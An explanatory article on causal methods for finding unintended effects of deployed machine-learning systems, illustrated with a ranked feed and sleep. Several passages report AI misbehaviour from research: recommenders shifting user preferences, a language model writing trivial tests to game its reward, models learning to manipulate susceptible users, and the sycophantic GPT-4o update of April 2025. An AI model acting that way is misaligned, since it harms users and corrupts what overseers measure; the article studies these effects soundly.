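# Causal inference for detecting unintended effects of deployed machine-learning systems

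## What an unintended effect is, and why usage logs do not reveal it

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what an action changes, rather than what tends to accompany it. Researchers apply it to machine learning to find out how a system already in use has affected the people and institutions around it. Developers wanted some of these effects, but they never specified others. For example, a feed that ranks posts may change how long its readers sleep, and a pricing program may change what rival shops charge.

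A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters are fitted to data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the machine-learning system, which also includes the data pipelines, the serving software, the application that uses the predictions and the people who act on them. A model is deployed once its outputs reach live users or inform real decisions. Its objective is the quantity its developers trained or tuned it to improve, such as clicks or predictive accuracy.

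An unintended effect is a change in the world that the deployed model causes and that its objective does not specify. The change need not be harmful, as when a route planner makes a residential street quieter, and developers can foresee it and still leave it out of the objective. An effect is defined relative to what would have been in place instead, which could be nothing, an older model, a simple rule, or a person deciding alone. For example, an app's feed might worsen sleep compared with having no app but improve it compared with last year's ranking.

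### Effects, errors and drift

Engineers who monitor a model in production mostly measure things other than its unintended effects. One is predictive performance, the agreement between the model's predictions and what later happened. A wrong prediction may change nothing, as when a filter misfiles an advertisement that the recipient would have ignored anyway. More important here, a model can cause harm even when its predictions are correct. A feed can predict perfectly which post will hold someone's attention at one in the morning, and keep that person awake by showing it. Accuracy metrics don't measure the lost sleep because the model doesn't predict sleep.

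Engineers also watch for drift, but as Naveed and colleagues note, detecting it establishes neither its cause nor its downstream consequences. Feature drift is a shift in the distribution of the model's inputs relative to the training data or some reference period, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A clothing shop's model meets feature drift every autumn because customers start searching for coats, which the model did not cause. A feed that has disturbed sleep at a steady rate since launch may set off no drift alarm, either because the reference period began after launch or because sleep is not among the inputs. Drift can sometimes be an effect of the model, since a model can alter the data on which engineers judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) analyses this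 source of bias with causal tools.

In their review of 94 sources on production monitoring, the most common topics were operational performance (speed, error rates, cost), feature drift, safety and shifts in the model's outputs. Downstream impact on users and the business came up less often, and no source covered the whole production system. Even a monitor that tracks downstream impact records a level, such as complaints per week. A count of complaints cannot show whether there would have been fewer without the model.

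### The missing outcome

Statisticians put that question in terms of potential outcomes. Take one person, Ana, and let Y be 1 if she sleeps poorly this month and 0 if she does not. Y(1) is the value Y would take if Ana had the ranked feed, and Y(0) the value it would take if she did not. The effect of the feed on Ana is Y(1) − Y(0). If she has the feed, the log can at best contain Y(1), and Y(0) is missing; if she lacks it, the reverse. With T = 1 for people who have the feed and T = 0 for the rest, the recorded outcome is

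Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

so every row of a log contains half of what the calculation needs. More rows bring more halves.

Comparing Ana with herself a month earlier does not solve the problem. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin. The person before the tablet and the person after it are two separate units, each with one outcome missing, and the headache might have passed anyway. The comparison works only if the outcome would have stayed the same without treatment, which nobody can check from those two observations.

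Since individual effects cannbe measured directly, most studies estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. If 25% of users would sleep poorly with the feed and 22% without it, the average effect is 3 percentage points. The average can hide effects on individuals. A feed that causes poor sleep in 10% of users and prevents it in another 10% has an average effect of zero.

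Writing Ana's outcome as Y(1) also requires two assumptions. The first is no interference, meaning that her outcome does not depend on who else has the feed. This assumption fails if a friend with the ranked feed sends her links at midnight. The second is that "the ranked feed" refers to a single version. If the company ships a new ranking every week, Y(1) is ambiguous until someone specifies the version.

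### A ranked feed and poor sleep

Suppose an app has 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. The company offered its ranked feed mainly to the most active people, so 800 of the heavy users have it and only 200 of the light ones. Poor sleep affects 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users, whatever feed they see. The feed therefore has no effect on anyone's sleep. The logs look like this:

| | With ranked feed | Without ranked feed |
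|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who sleep poorly | 320 of 800 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Light users who sleep poorly | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All users who sleep poorly | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

An analyst who reads only the bottom row finds poor sleep more than twice as common among people with the ranked feed (34%) as among people without it (16%). The whole 18-point gap arises because heavy users make up four-fifths of the first group and one-fifth of the second. Poor sleep affects 40% of heavy users and 10% of other users in both groups, so the averages are 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Heavy use is a confounder here, a common cause of exposure to the model and of the outcome.

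The remedy is to compare like with like and then average both sides over the same mix. Within heavy users the difference is 40% − 40% = 0, within light users 10% − 10% = 0, and any weighted average of two zeros is zero. In general, writing U for the confounder,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = sum over each value u of { E[Y | T = 1, U = u] − E[Y | T = 0, U = u] } × P(U = u)

where the vertical bar means "among those with". Ding sets this formula beside the raw difference in means. Both use the same within-group averages; the raw difference weights them by two different populations, P(U = u | T = 1) for the treated and P(U = u | T = 0) for the untreated.

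The formula requires data on U, how heavily people use the app. If the log never recorded it, the analyst can only compare the 34% of people with the feed who sleep poorly with the 16% of those without it. A rough substitute for U may not help much. Suppose the log contains a label that puts 80% of users in the correct group and 20% in the wrong one, at random. Among those labelled heavy users, 260 of 680 people with the feed sleep poorly (38%), against 80 of 320 without it (25%). Among those labelled light users, the figures are 25% and 12%. The adjusted difference is still about 13 points, down from 18, so the label has removed only about a quarter of the false effect.

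The analyst also cannot tell from the data whether a confounder is missing, because the table looks the same either way. The assumption that the recorded variables capture every common cause is called ignorability or unconfoundedness, among other names, and Ding calls it fundamentally untestable. The analyst can still argue for it from knowledge of how people came to have the feed.

Confounding can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers a health score by about 0.5 on average, though it helps some of them. A doctor who knows how the treatment will affect each patient treats only those whose score it will not lower, and treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than untreated ones. When the doctor instead assigns treatment by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. No real doctor has such knowledge,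 but people bias usage logs in the same direction when they switch a feature on because they expect to benefit and switch it off when they do not.

### Causal graphs

The ranked-feed calculation relied on assumptions about which variables affect which. A causal graph shows such assumptions by drawing each variable as a point and each assumed direct effect as an arrow from cause to effect. In the example, arrows run from heavy use to the ranked feed and to poor sleep, and there is no arrow from the feed to sleep.

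Causal graphs come with a notation that distinguishes intervening on a variable from observing it, which ordinary probability notation cannot do. P(Y | T = 1) is the share of poor sleepers among people who happen to have the feed, 34% in the example. P(Y | do(T = 1)) is the share if someone gave everybody the feed, which is 25% (half of 40% plus half of 10%). Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, describes the do-operator as surgery on the graph that deletes every arrow into T and leaves the rest unchanged. The distribution of Y is then read from the modified graph. The online *Causal Reasoning Book*, a text on causal methods for computing systems, gives the example of a new product feature. People who found the feature themselves may be unusually active, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what would happen if the company assigned it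 to people.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If the ranked feed makes people go to bed later, and they sleep poorly as a result, bedtime is a mediator. An analyst who compares only people with the same bedtime removes the part of the feed's effect on sleep that passes through bedtime.

Confounders and mediators can be indistinguishable in a log. The table above could also describe a company that gave the feed to 1,000 of its 2,000 users at random. Of those given the feed, 800 became heavy users, compared with 200 of the others, and heavy use worsened sleep. In this case the feed raised poor sleep by 18 points, entirely through heavier use, and the comparison within groups, which gave the right answer before, wrongly gives zero. The two cases differ in whether heavy use came before or after the feed, so an analyst cannot distinguish them using a log that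 stores only each user's current activity level.

In an example from the *Causal Reasoning Book*, the decision to launch a new search algorithm depends on whether the click data are split by user activity. The new algorithm gets clicks on 54 of 1,000 queries and the current one on 50 of 1,000, so the new one seems better. But it does worse within each group of users, with clicks on 4 of 200 queries against 10 of 400 for low-activity users, and 50 of 800 against 40 of 600 for high-activity users. Averaged over the same mix of users, the rates are roughly 5.0% for the new algorithm and 5.4% for the current one. The book treats activity as a confounder and prefers the split figures, but adds that splitting further by query difficulty could reverse the result again. Preferring the split figures seems right if active users merely happened to be searching while the new algorithm was running. If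 better results drew them in, activity is partly a consequence of the algorithm, and the split figures understate its effect.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and adjusting for it creates an association where none existed. Suppose a company assigns its ranked feed at random, 20% of people sleep poorly with or without it, and the company measures sleep through a survey inside the app. Half of the people with the feed answer, because they are in the app more. Without the feed, half of the poor sleepers answer, because they are awake and bored, but only a tenth of the good sleepers do. Per 1,000 people in each group, the survey then shows 100 poor sleepers among 500 respondents with the feed (20%) and 100 among 180 without it (56%), so the feed appears to protect sleep. Answering the survey is the collider, and the analyst conditioned on it by using the survey data. Usage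 logs routinely carry this risk because they cover only people who still use the product.

### Identification comes before estimation

Identification means showing that the effect could be computed from the data and the stated assumptions if the sample were unlimited. Estimation means calculating a good approximation of the effect from the actual sample. In the ranked-feed example, if the log records usage, the formula that averages over heavy and light users identifies the effect, and putting the percentages into that formula estimates it.

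Keeping the two apart guards against the common mistake of expecting a large log to make up for a bad comparison. A standard 95% confidence interval for the raw gap is 18 points plus or minus about 3.7 with 1,000 people in each group, and plus or minus about 0.1 with a million in each. The true effect is zero in both cases, so the extra data only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

Identifying an effect by adjustment also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the company had given the ranked feed to all 1,000 heavy users, there would be no heavy users without the feed to compare them with.

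How far to trust any of this depends on the graph. Imbens, an economist who works mostly with potential outcomes, grants that graphs state assumptions clearly, but he thinks that coming up with a believable graph is much harder than checking what follows from it. The hard part is persuading a sceptical audience that an arrow is absent, especially in social settings, where nearly everything plausibly affects everything else a little. The objection applies equally to claims about deployed models. For example, the claim that usage is the only thing that drives both the feed and sleep assumes that nothing else, such as shift work, age or a new baby, affects both, and usage logs cannot establish that.

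### Two senses of "counterfactual"

For a person who has the feed, Y(0) is a counterfactual, meaning the outcome that would have occurred without the model. Machine-learning practitioners also use "counterfactual" to mean something else, which causes confusion when a company says it has run a "counterfactual analysis" of its model.

In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) define a counterfactual as an if–then statement whose "if" part is untrue. In causal inference, the analyst specifies the "if" (no ranked feed) and estimates the "then" (how Ana would have slept). Explainable AI, which tries to make model outputs understandable, uses counterfactuals in the other direction: the analyst specifies the "then" and searches for an "if" that would produce it. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the counterfactual explanation could be that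 the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 4,000 higher.

That explanation describes the model, and if the model is deterministic, anyone with access can check it by entering the altered income. The causal question about the same loan might be whether the applicant would have fallen behind on rent had a loan officer made the decision, which nobody can observe once the model has made it. The explanation also reflects whatever correlations the model learned in training, so, as Shmueli and colleagues point out, it can recommend changes that would do nothing in reality. If the model's output depends on an unused credit card, an applicant who closes the card may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. Counterfactual explanations can suggest where to look for an effect, but they can't establish that the model had one.

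### What can stand in for the missing outcome

Nobody can observe Y(0) for a person who had the model, so each method of causal inference uses a substitute, usually a group average. A randomised experiment uses the average outcome of people randomly assigned not to have the model. Random assignment stops heavy use from influencing who gets the feed, even if nobody recorded heavy use, which no adjustment can do. A natural experiment relies on a rule or accident that assigned exposure almost at random. For example, applicants just below a score cut-off can stand in for those just above it if outcomes would otherwise have varied smoothly across the cut-off. Similarly, the change over time in a region without the model can stand in for the change in a region with it if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Estimates from logs use recorded cases that resemble the treated ones, which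 analysts match, reweight or feed into a statistical model of the outcome. These estimates require overlap and a record of every confounder, which in the ranked-feed case means a record of usage from before the feed arrived.

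## Drawing the system's causal graph to list possible side effects

Analysts can measure only the effects someone has thought to look for, so it helps to draw the causal graph of the whole system before choosing any data and use it to list possible side effects. Three variables (heavy use, the ranked feed and poor sleep) were enough to explain a misleading table. A graph for finding side effects has to be larger because it follows the model's output through the software and people that respond to it, all the way to the data engineers will use to train the next version.

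### The procedure

Drawing the graph starts with listing its nodes, roughly in the order they occur: the inputs the model reads, its prediction, the decision that software or a person makes with it, the human response, the outcomes for users and others, and the training data for the next period. Prediction and decision get separate nodes, even where code turns one into the other automatically, because a company can change its ranking rule without changing the model, and a doctor can overrule a risk score.

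The analyst then draws the arrows and writes down a reason for each. Some reasons come from the system's code, as they did when researchers drew a causal graph of Bing's advertising system. Arrows that depend on human behaviour rest on earlier experiments or merely on a plausible mechanism. Recording the basis for each arrow lets a sceptic dispute one without rejecting the whole graph. It is safer to include a doubtful arrow, because including it only allows for an effect, which may turn out to be zero, while omitting it assumes there is no direct effect.

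A causal graph cannot contain loops, but deployed systems contain many. For example, a system's ranking changes people's tastes, their tastes change what they click, and their clicks change the ranking. Giving each variable a date removes the loop, because no arrow then points backwards in time. May's ranking affects June's tastes, which affect June's clicks, which affect July's ranking.

Next, the analyst marks the objective and the period over which it is measured, since clicks in one visit and clicks over a year are different objectives. Finally, the analyst follows the arrows forward from the prediction. Every variable they reach, apart from the objective, is a possible unintended effect.

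### A feed ranked by predicted clicks

For example, an app might predict how likely a user is to click each available post and show the posts from most to least likely. Engineers train the model to predict accurately, and ranking posts by its predictions increases clicks. The graph below simplifies this by treating clicks in the current visit as the objective.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Past clicks → predicted clicks | The model reads the click history |
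| Predicted clicks → order of posts | The code sorts by the prediction |
| Order of posts → clicks in this visit (objective) | People mostly click what they see first |
| Order of posts → time spent scrolling | A run of attractive posts makes it harder to stop |
| Time spent scrolling → clicks in this visit | Longer visits bring more posts into view |
| Time spent scrolling → bedtime → sleep | Late scrolling postpones going to bed |
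| Order of posts → mood and beliefs | People react to what they read |
| Order of posts → later tastes | Repeated exposure can raise interest in a topic |
| Order of posts → who keeps using the app | People leave when the top posts bore or annoy them |
| Clicks in this visit → what publishers write | Publishers see click counts and imitate what worked |
| Order of posts and clicks → next training data | The log holds clicks only for posts the app displayed |
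| Next training data → next model | Engineers retrain on the log |
| Shift work → time spent scrolling and sleep | Night workers scroll at odd hours and sleep badly anyway |

The possible side effects are the variables that can be reached by following the arrows from predicted clicks: time spent scrolling, bedtime, sleep, mood, beliefs, later tastes, the make-up of the user base, what publishers write, the next training data and the next model. No path leads from predicted clicks to past clicks or shift work, so the model cannot have affected them, but shift work stays in the graph because it could confound a comparison of sleep between heavy and light scrollers. An analyst who had started from user complaints would probably have found the possible effects on sleep and mood but missed the one on what publishers write.

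There is some evidence for the arrows from content to people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which displayed content affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. Content may also affect who keeps using the app. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how an outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. None of this establishes that an arrow matters in a particular app, so the exercise produces a list of things to measure.

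### Which effects the objective rewards

Some of these changes help the system get more clicks, and others are by-products. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to separate the two with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the system makes, here the order of posts. A utility node is the quantity that training maximises, and no arrows leave it. Every other variable is a chance node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the system has that information when it chooses.

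In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. There is an instrumental control incentive on opinions if the system's influence on opinions, taken by itself, makes a difference to clicks. To define this exactly, let D be the decision, U the utility, X some other variable, and X_d the value X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every policy that maximises expected utility, some alternative decision d gives

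E[U(X_d) | information available] ≠ E[U | information available]

where U(X_d) is the utility if the system keeps its actual decision but X takes the value that d would have produced.

Suppose a month of sensational posts gives Ana a taste for them, and she clicks on 12 posts in every 100. After a month of calm posts, she would not have that taste and would click on 6, so sensational posts are the optimal choice. Suppose also that she would click on 8 if she saw sensational posts but her taste stayed as the calm month would have left it. Since 8 differs from 12, there is an instrumental control incentive on her taste, and 4 of the 6 extra clicks come through it. Those 4 clicks are an indirect effect, the simplest case of what statisticians call a path-specific effect. If she would have clicked on 12 even without the changed taste, the change would be a by-product.

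Nobody has these numbers when drawing the graph, but the graph alone supports a weaker test. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the graph would produce the incentive. If the graph is right, the test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot confirm one. Because the path must start at the decision, the test excludes things the system would benefit from but cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but cannot cause it.

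The test's results for the feed depend on the objective. If the objective counts only clicks in the current visit, time spent scrolling lies on a path to it, but later tastes, the make-up of the user base and the publishers' output do not, so any change in those three is incidental. If it counts clicks over the whole year, all three lie on such a path, because each affects what people click later. Whether sleep does too depends on an arrow missing from the table, from sleep to the next day's clicks. If tired people click more, a system that maximises yearly clicks could get more of them by keeping people up.

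The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy would cause. Researchers have since defined a broader "impact incentive" that covers influence on a variable whether or not it serves the objective. An audit of a deployed system should still start with the full list of downstream variables, since poor sleep harms Ana equally whether or not it serves the objective. Distinguishing effects that serve the objective from side effects helps with forecasting, because if changing tastes brings in clicks, a better optimiser will probably change them more.

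It also suggests a repair. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing those preferences. Because the model has to predict what the user would click if their preferences hadn't changed, engineers might train it on posts shown individually, without the influence of earlier ones. But the arrow from posts to preferences remains, so the feed can still change preferences by accident.

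### When the training procedure lengthens the horizon

Engineers may wrongly believe that a system counts only immediate clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike study auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a click predictor can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

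In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate forecast for both is zero. But forecasting above 0.5 for one number removes the random variation in the other at the next step, which reduces accuracy now and improves it later. Learners almost never found this strategy under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often used the strategy, although the loss function was unchanged.

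They then built a toy news recommender and ran it 20 times with the outer selection loop and 20 times without. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, and both the user base and users' interests shifted faster. Only learners with accuracy above 60% caused more shift with the loop than without it; weaker learners caused less. The shifts are not evidence about real readers, because the simulation's rules increased users' interest in a topic whenever the recommender put it on top. But the experiment shows that changing the training method can enlarge a side effect while the stated objective stays the same. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, suppressed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

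The graph needs a node for how engineers select models. If a team trains its ranking model on single clicks but keeps whichever version earned the most clicks over a quarter, the selection process is in effect an outer training loop with a three-month horizon. Users' later tastes then lie on a causal path to the quarterly click total, which determines which version the team keeps.

### Estimating a preference shift before launch

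A causal graph can show which side effects are possible, but not how large they would be. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how far a new recommender would shift its users' preferences before it is deployed. They start from a log of the lists each user saw and the items each user chose. A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from this history, and an assumed choice rule converts those preferences into the probability that the user will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices users made. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the analyst has it propose a list, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

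Measuring a side effect requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use two: the preferences users started with, and the preferences users would have developed under a recommender that shows items at random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. They score the items users chose under a given recommender by users' preferences at the time and by each baseline. If the items score much lower by the baselines than by the preferences at the time, users came to like things they would not otherwise have liked.

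| Score of the chosen items, by | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon, with penalty for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement and the worst scores on both baselines, as expected from the path test. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, but less, and only incidentally. Adding the baseline scores to the training objective reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would have been without the system's influence.

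All users were simulated. Their preferences were directions on a circle and changed according to a rule from economic theory. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users more predictable in some regions so that a long-horizon system would gain from shifting their preferences there. The log held 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The figures in the table also come from systems trained and scored using the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can access. When scored with the learned user model instead, the unpenalised long-horizon system got 1.28 on initial preferences and 2.05 on random-list preferences, although both true values were negative. The learned model underestimated the shift, but the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one.

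An analyst could check real people's predicted choices but never their predicted preferences. The forecast would also depend on the choice rule and on a log varied enough to resemble what the new recommender would show (the overlap condition). The method is best used to decide which shifts to test for in an experiment.

### Diagrams of language models

Researchers now draw the same diagrams for language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat series of actions that earned high reward. Under ordinary training, each action has a path to every later reward, so the model has a control incentive over all the states in between. *MONA* instead optimises each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, which removes the paths to later rewards.

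They tested this on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better, held-back tests. Under the alternative method, with the same rewards at each step, measured reward was lower and the code was better. The test cases have the same role here as tastes in the feed example. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee any particular behaviour, and that it does not stop cheating within one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers.

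The graph may also lack an arrow that developers want, from something they care about to the system's objective. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw a system that answers questions about the weather from a few measurements. Nobody records sunshine, so feedback on answers about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about the system's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct, because answers that evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward as honest ones. Similarly, if the company running the feed does not measure sleep, training cannot favour the less harmful of two rankings that earn equal clicks.

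*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has language models draw the diagram themselves before acting and revise it as they act. On a benchmark of 4,050 risky coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, 31% with an ordinary safety prompt and 18% with neither. The software checks each diagram for loops and disconnected parts but cannot check whether the arrows are correct. The higher refusal rate is therefore evidence that drawing the diagram makes a model more cautious, but it is little evidence that the diagrams are accurate.

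### From incentive to behaviour

A path through a variable in the graph doesn't show that a model uses that variable, but sometimes models do. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss such an effect.

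A real system may not exploit every incentive in its causal graph, because *Agent Incentives* is about optimal policies and real systems fall short of them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most did not use them fully. But a system that fails to exploit an incentive is not necessarily indifferent to it. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, the system may lack the ability. A more capable successor might then exploit the incentive with no change to the graph.

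### Missing arrows

This procedure can find only the side effects that follow from arrows people thought to include. If the graph omits the arrow from clicks to what publishers write, publishers won't appear on the list of candidates, however much data is collected on users. A published example shows how easily an arrow can be left out. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a graph of language models that learn to get higher scores from an automatic scorer by giving longer, more confident or more heavily formatted answers. Arrows run from the answer to its surface features and on to the score, while unobserved aspects of people's preferences affect both the score and their real satisfaction. No chain of arrows leads from the answer to real satisfaction. This is a fair picture of padding, but as a graph of the whole training process it would mean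 that no answer could satisfy people more than another.

Causal discovery algorithms learn the graph from data, which might help avoid such omissions. They look for variables that are associated overall but become independent when a third variable is held fixed. An example with three variables shows the difficulty with this approach. Suppose a log of 1,000 users records whether each user's feed is mostly angry posts, whether their visits are long, and whether they write angry comments.

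| | Angry feed | Other feed |
|---|---|---|
| Long visits: users who write angry comments | 210 of 350 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Short visits: users who write angry comments | 30 of 150 (20%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| All users who write angry comments | 240 of 500 (48%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

Feed and comments are associated overall and independent among users with visits of the same length. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

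- angry feed → long visits → angry comments
- angry comments → long visits → angry feed
- angry feed ← long visits → angry comments

If the first graph is true, giving everyone the angry feed would raise the share of angry commenters from 32% to 48% compared with giving it to no one. If either of the other two is true, the share would not change. All three graphs fit the table perfectly, and a larger sample would not tell them apart, just as the heavy-use table fitted both a confounder and a mediator. The data do count against a fourth graph, in which visit length is a collider and nothing else connects feed and comments, because feed and comments would then be independent overall. Discovery algorithms can therefore rule out some graphs, but they generally return a set of equally supported ones. Even ruling out graphs this way requires assuming that no unrecorded variable, such as a person's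 temper, affects feed, visit length and comments.

The path test cannot show which graph is correct either, because its result depends on the graph. With angry comments as the objective, the first graph admits an incentive to lengthen visits and the other two do not. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note more generally in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. Timing can distinguish the graphs, as with heavy use. If the angry posts arrived before visits grew longer, the second and third graphs are ruled out. Assigning the angry feed at random would provide stronger evidence, since only the first graph predicts that visits and comments would change in response.

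Language models are another source of outside information. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) prompts a model to choose among four answers about a pair of variables (the first affects the second, the second affects the first, neither affects the other, or don't know) and treats the choice as fallible evidence. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for pairs of variables well above chance. It attributes this to the causal claims in scientific writing, since the model has run no experiments. Language models are therefore useful for suggesting arrows a team has overlooked. They are likely to be less reliable about the direct effects of something nobody has written about yet, such as a ranking rule a company introduced last month.

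## Choosing the comparison, the outcomes and the sample size

A causal graph shows what a model might have changed. To measure any of these effects, the analyst has to decide what to compare the model with, which outcomes to record and how many people to include. A bad choice on any of these can cause the analysis to miss harm.

### Four comparisons, four answers

Suppose 27% of an app's users sleep poorly with its current ranked feed. The figure would be 24% without the app, 25% if the app showed the newest posts first, 29% under last year's ranking, and 27% if human editors chose the posts. The feed's effect on poor sleep is therefore +3, +2, −2 or 0 percentage points, depending on the comparison. All four answers are correct, so a company could truthfully advertise the 2-point improvement over last year's ranking.

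Which comparison to use depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether to allow the app needs a comparison with no app. Engineers about to replace last year's ranking need to compare the new one with it. Comparing against the newest-first feed, which uses a simple rule, separates the effect of the ranking model from the effect of having a feed at all. A publisher thinking of automating its editors' work needs a comparison with the editors. Likewise, a bank replacing its loan officers needs to know how the officers decide alone.

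Companies mostly test each new version against the current one, so a series of tests can miss a large change that builds up gradually. If each of 20 updates raises poor sleep by 0.2 points, every update looks harmless compared with the version before it, but together they add 4 points.

### Three baselines for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

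reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline state)

where β sets how much side effects matter. They compare three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now but skipped its latest action.

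The baselines were tested in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent walks through a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so using that state as the baseline makes the diner's meal count as a side effect. With this baseline, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt under two of the three ways of measuring the difference between states. It did not learn to do this with the other two baselines, because the diner would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

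In another environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it along until it broke. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a change. In most versions, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline removed this incentive because it penalises the rescue only once, when it happens.

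The stepwise baseline has a different weakness: it can miss delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding an incentive for the agent to undo its own work.

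The three baselines correspond to comparisons analysts make when studying deployed systems. Suppose 20% of users slept poorly before the app launched and, as above, 27% do now.

| Baseline | Poor sleep under the baseline | Apparent effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: users before the launch | 20% | +7 points |
| Inaction: the app never launched | 24% | +3 points |
| Stepwise inaction: the company switches the feed off this month | 26% | +1 point |

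The before-and-after comparison overstates the feed's effect by 4 points, which would have arisen anyway, perhaps because of a hot summer. Switching the feed off for a month misses 2 of the 3 points it caused, because people keep the late bedtimes they have already acquired. Testing each update against the previous one also misses these lasting effects.

Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Similarly, if a hospital measures a risk score's effect by switching it off after nurses have stopped doing their own checks, the score will look better than it would in a comparison with nurses who had never used it.

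### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can choose a sensible comparison but record the wrong outcomes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

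The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

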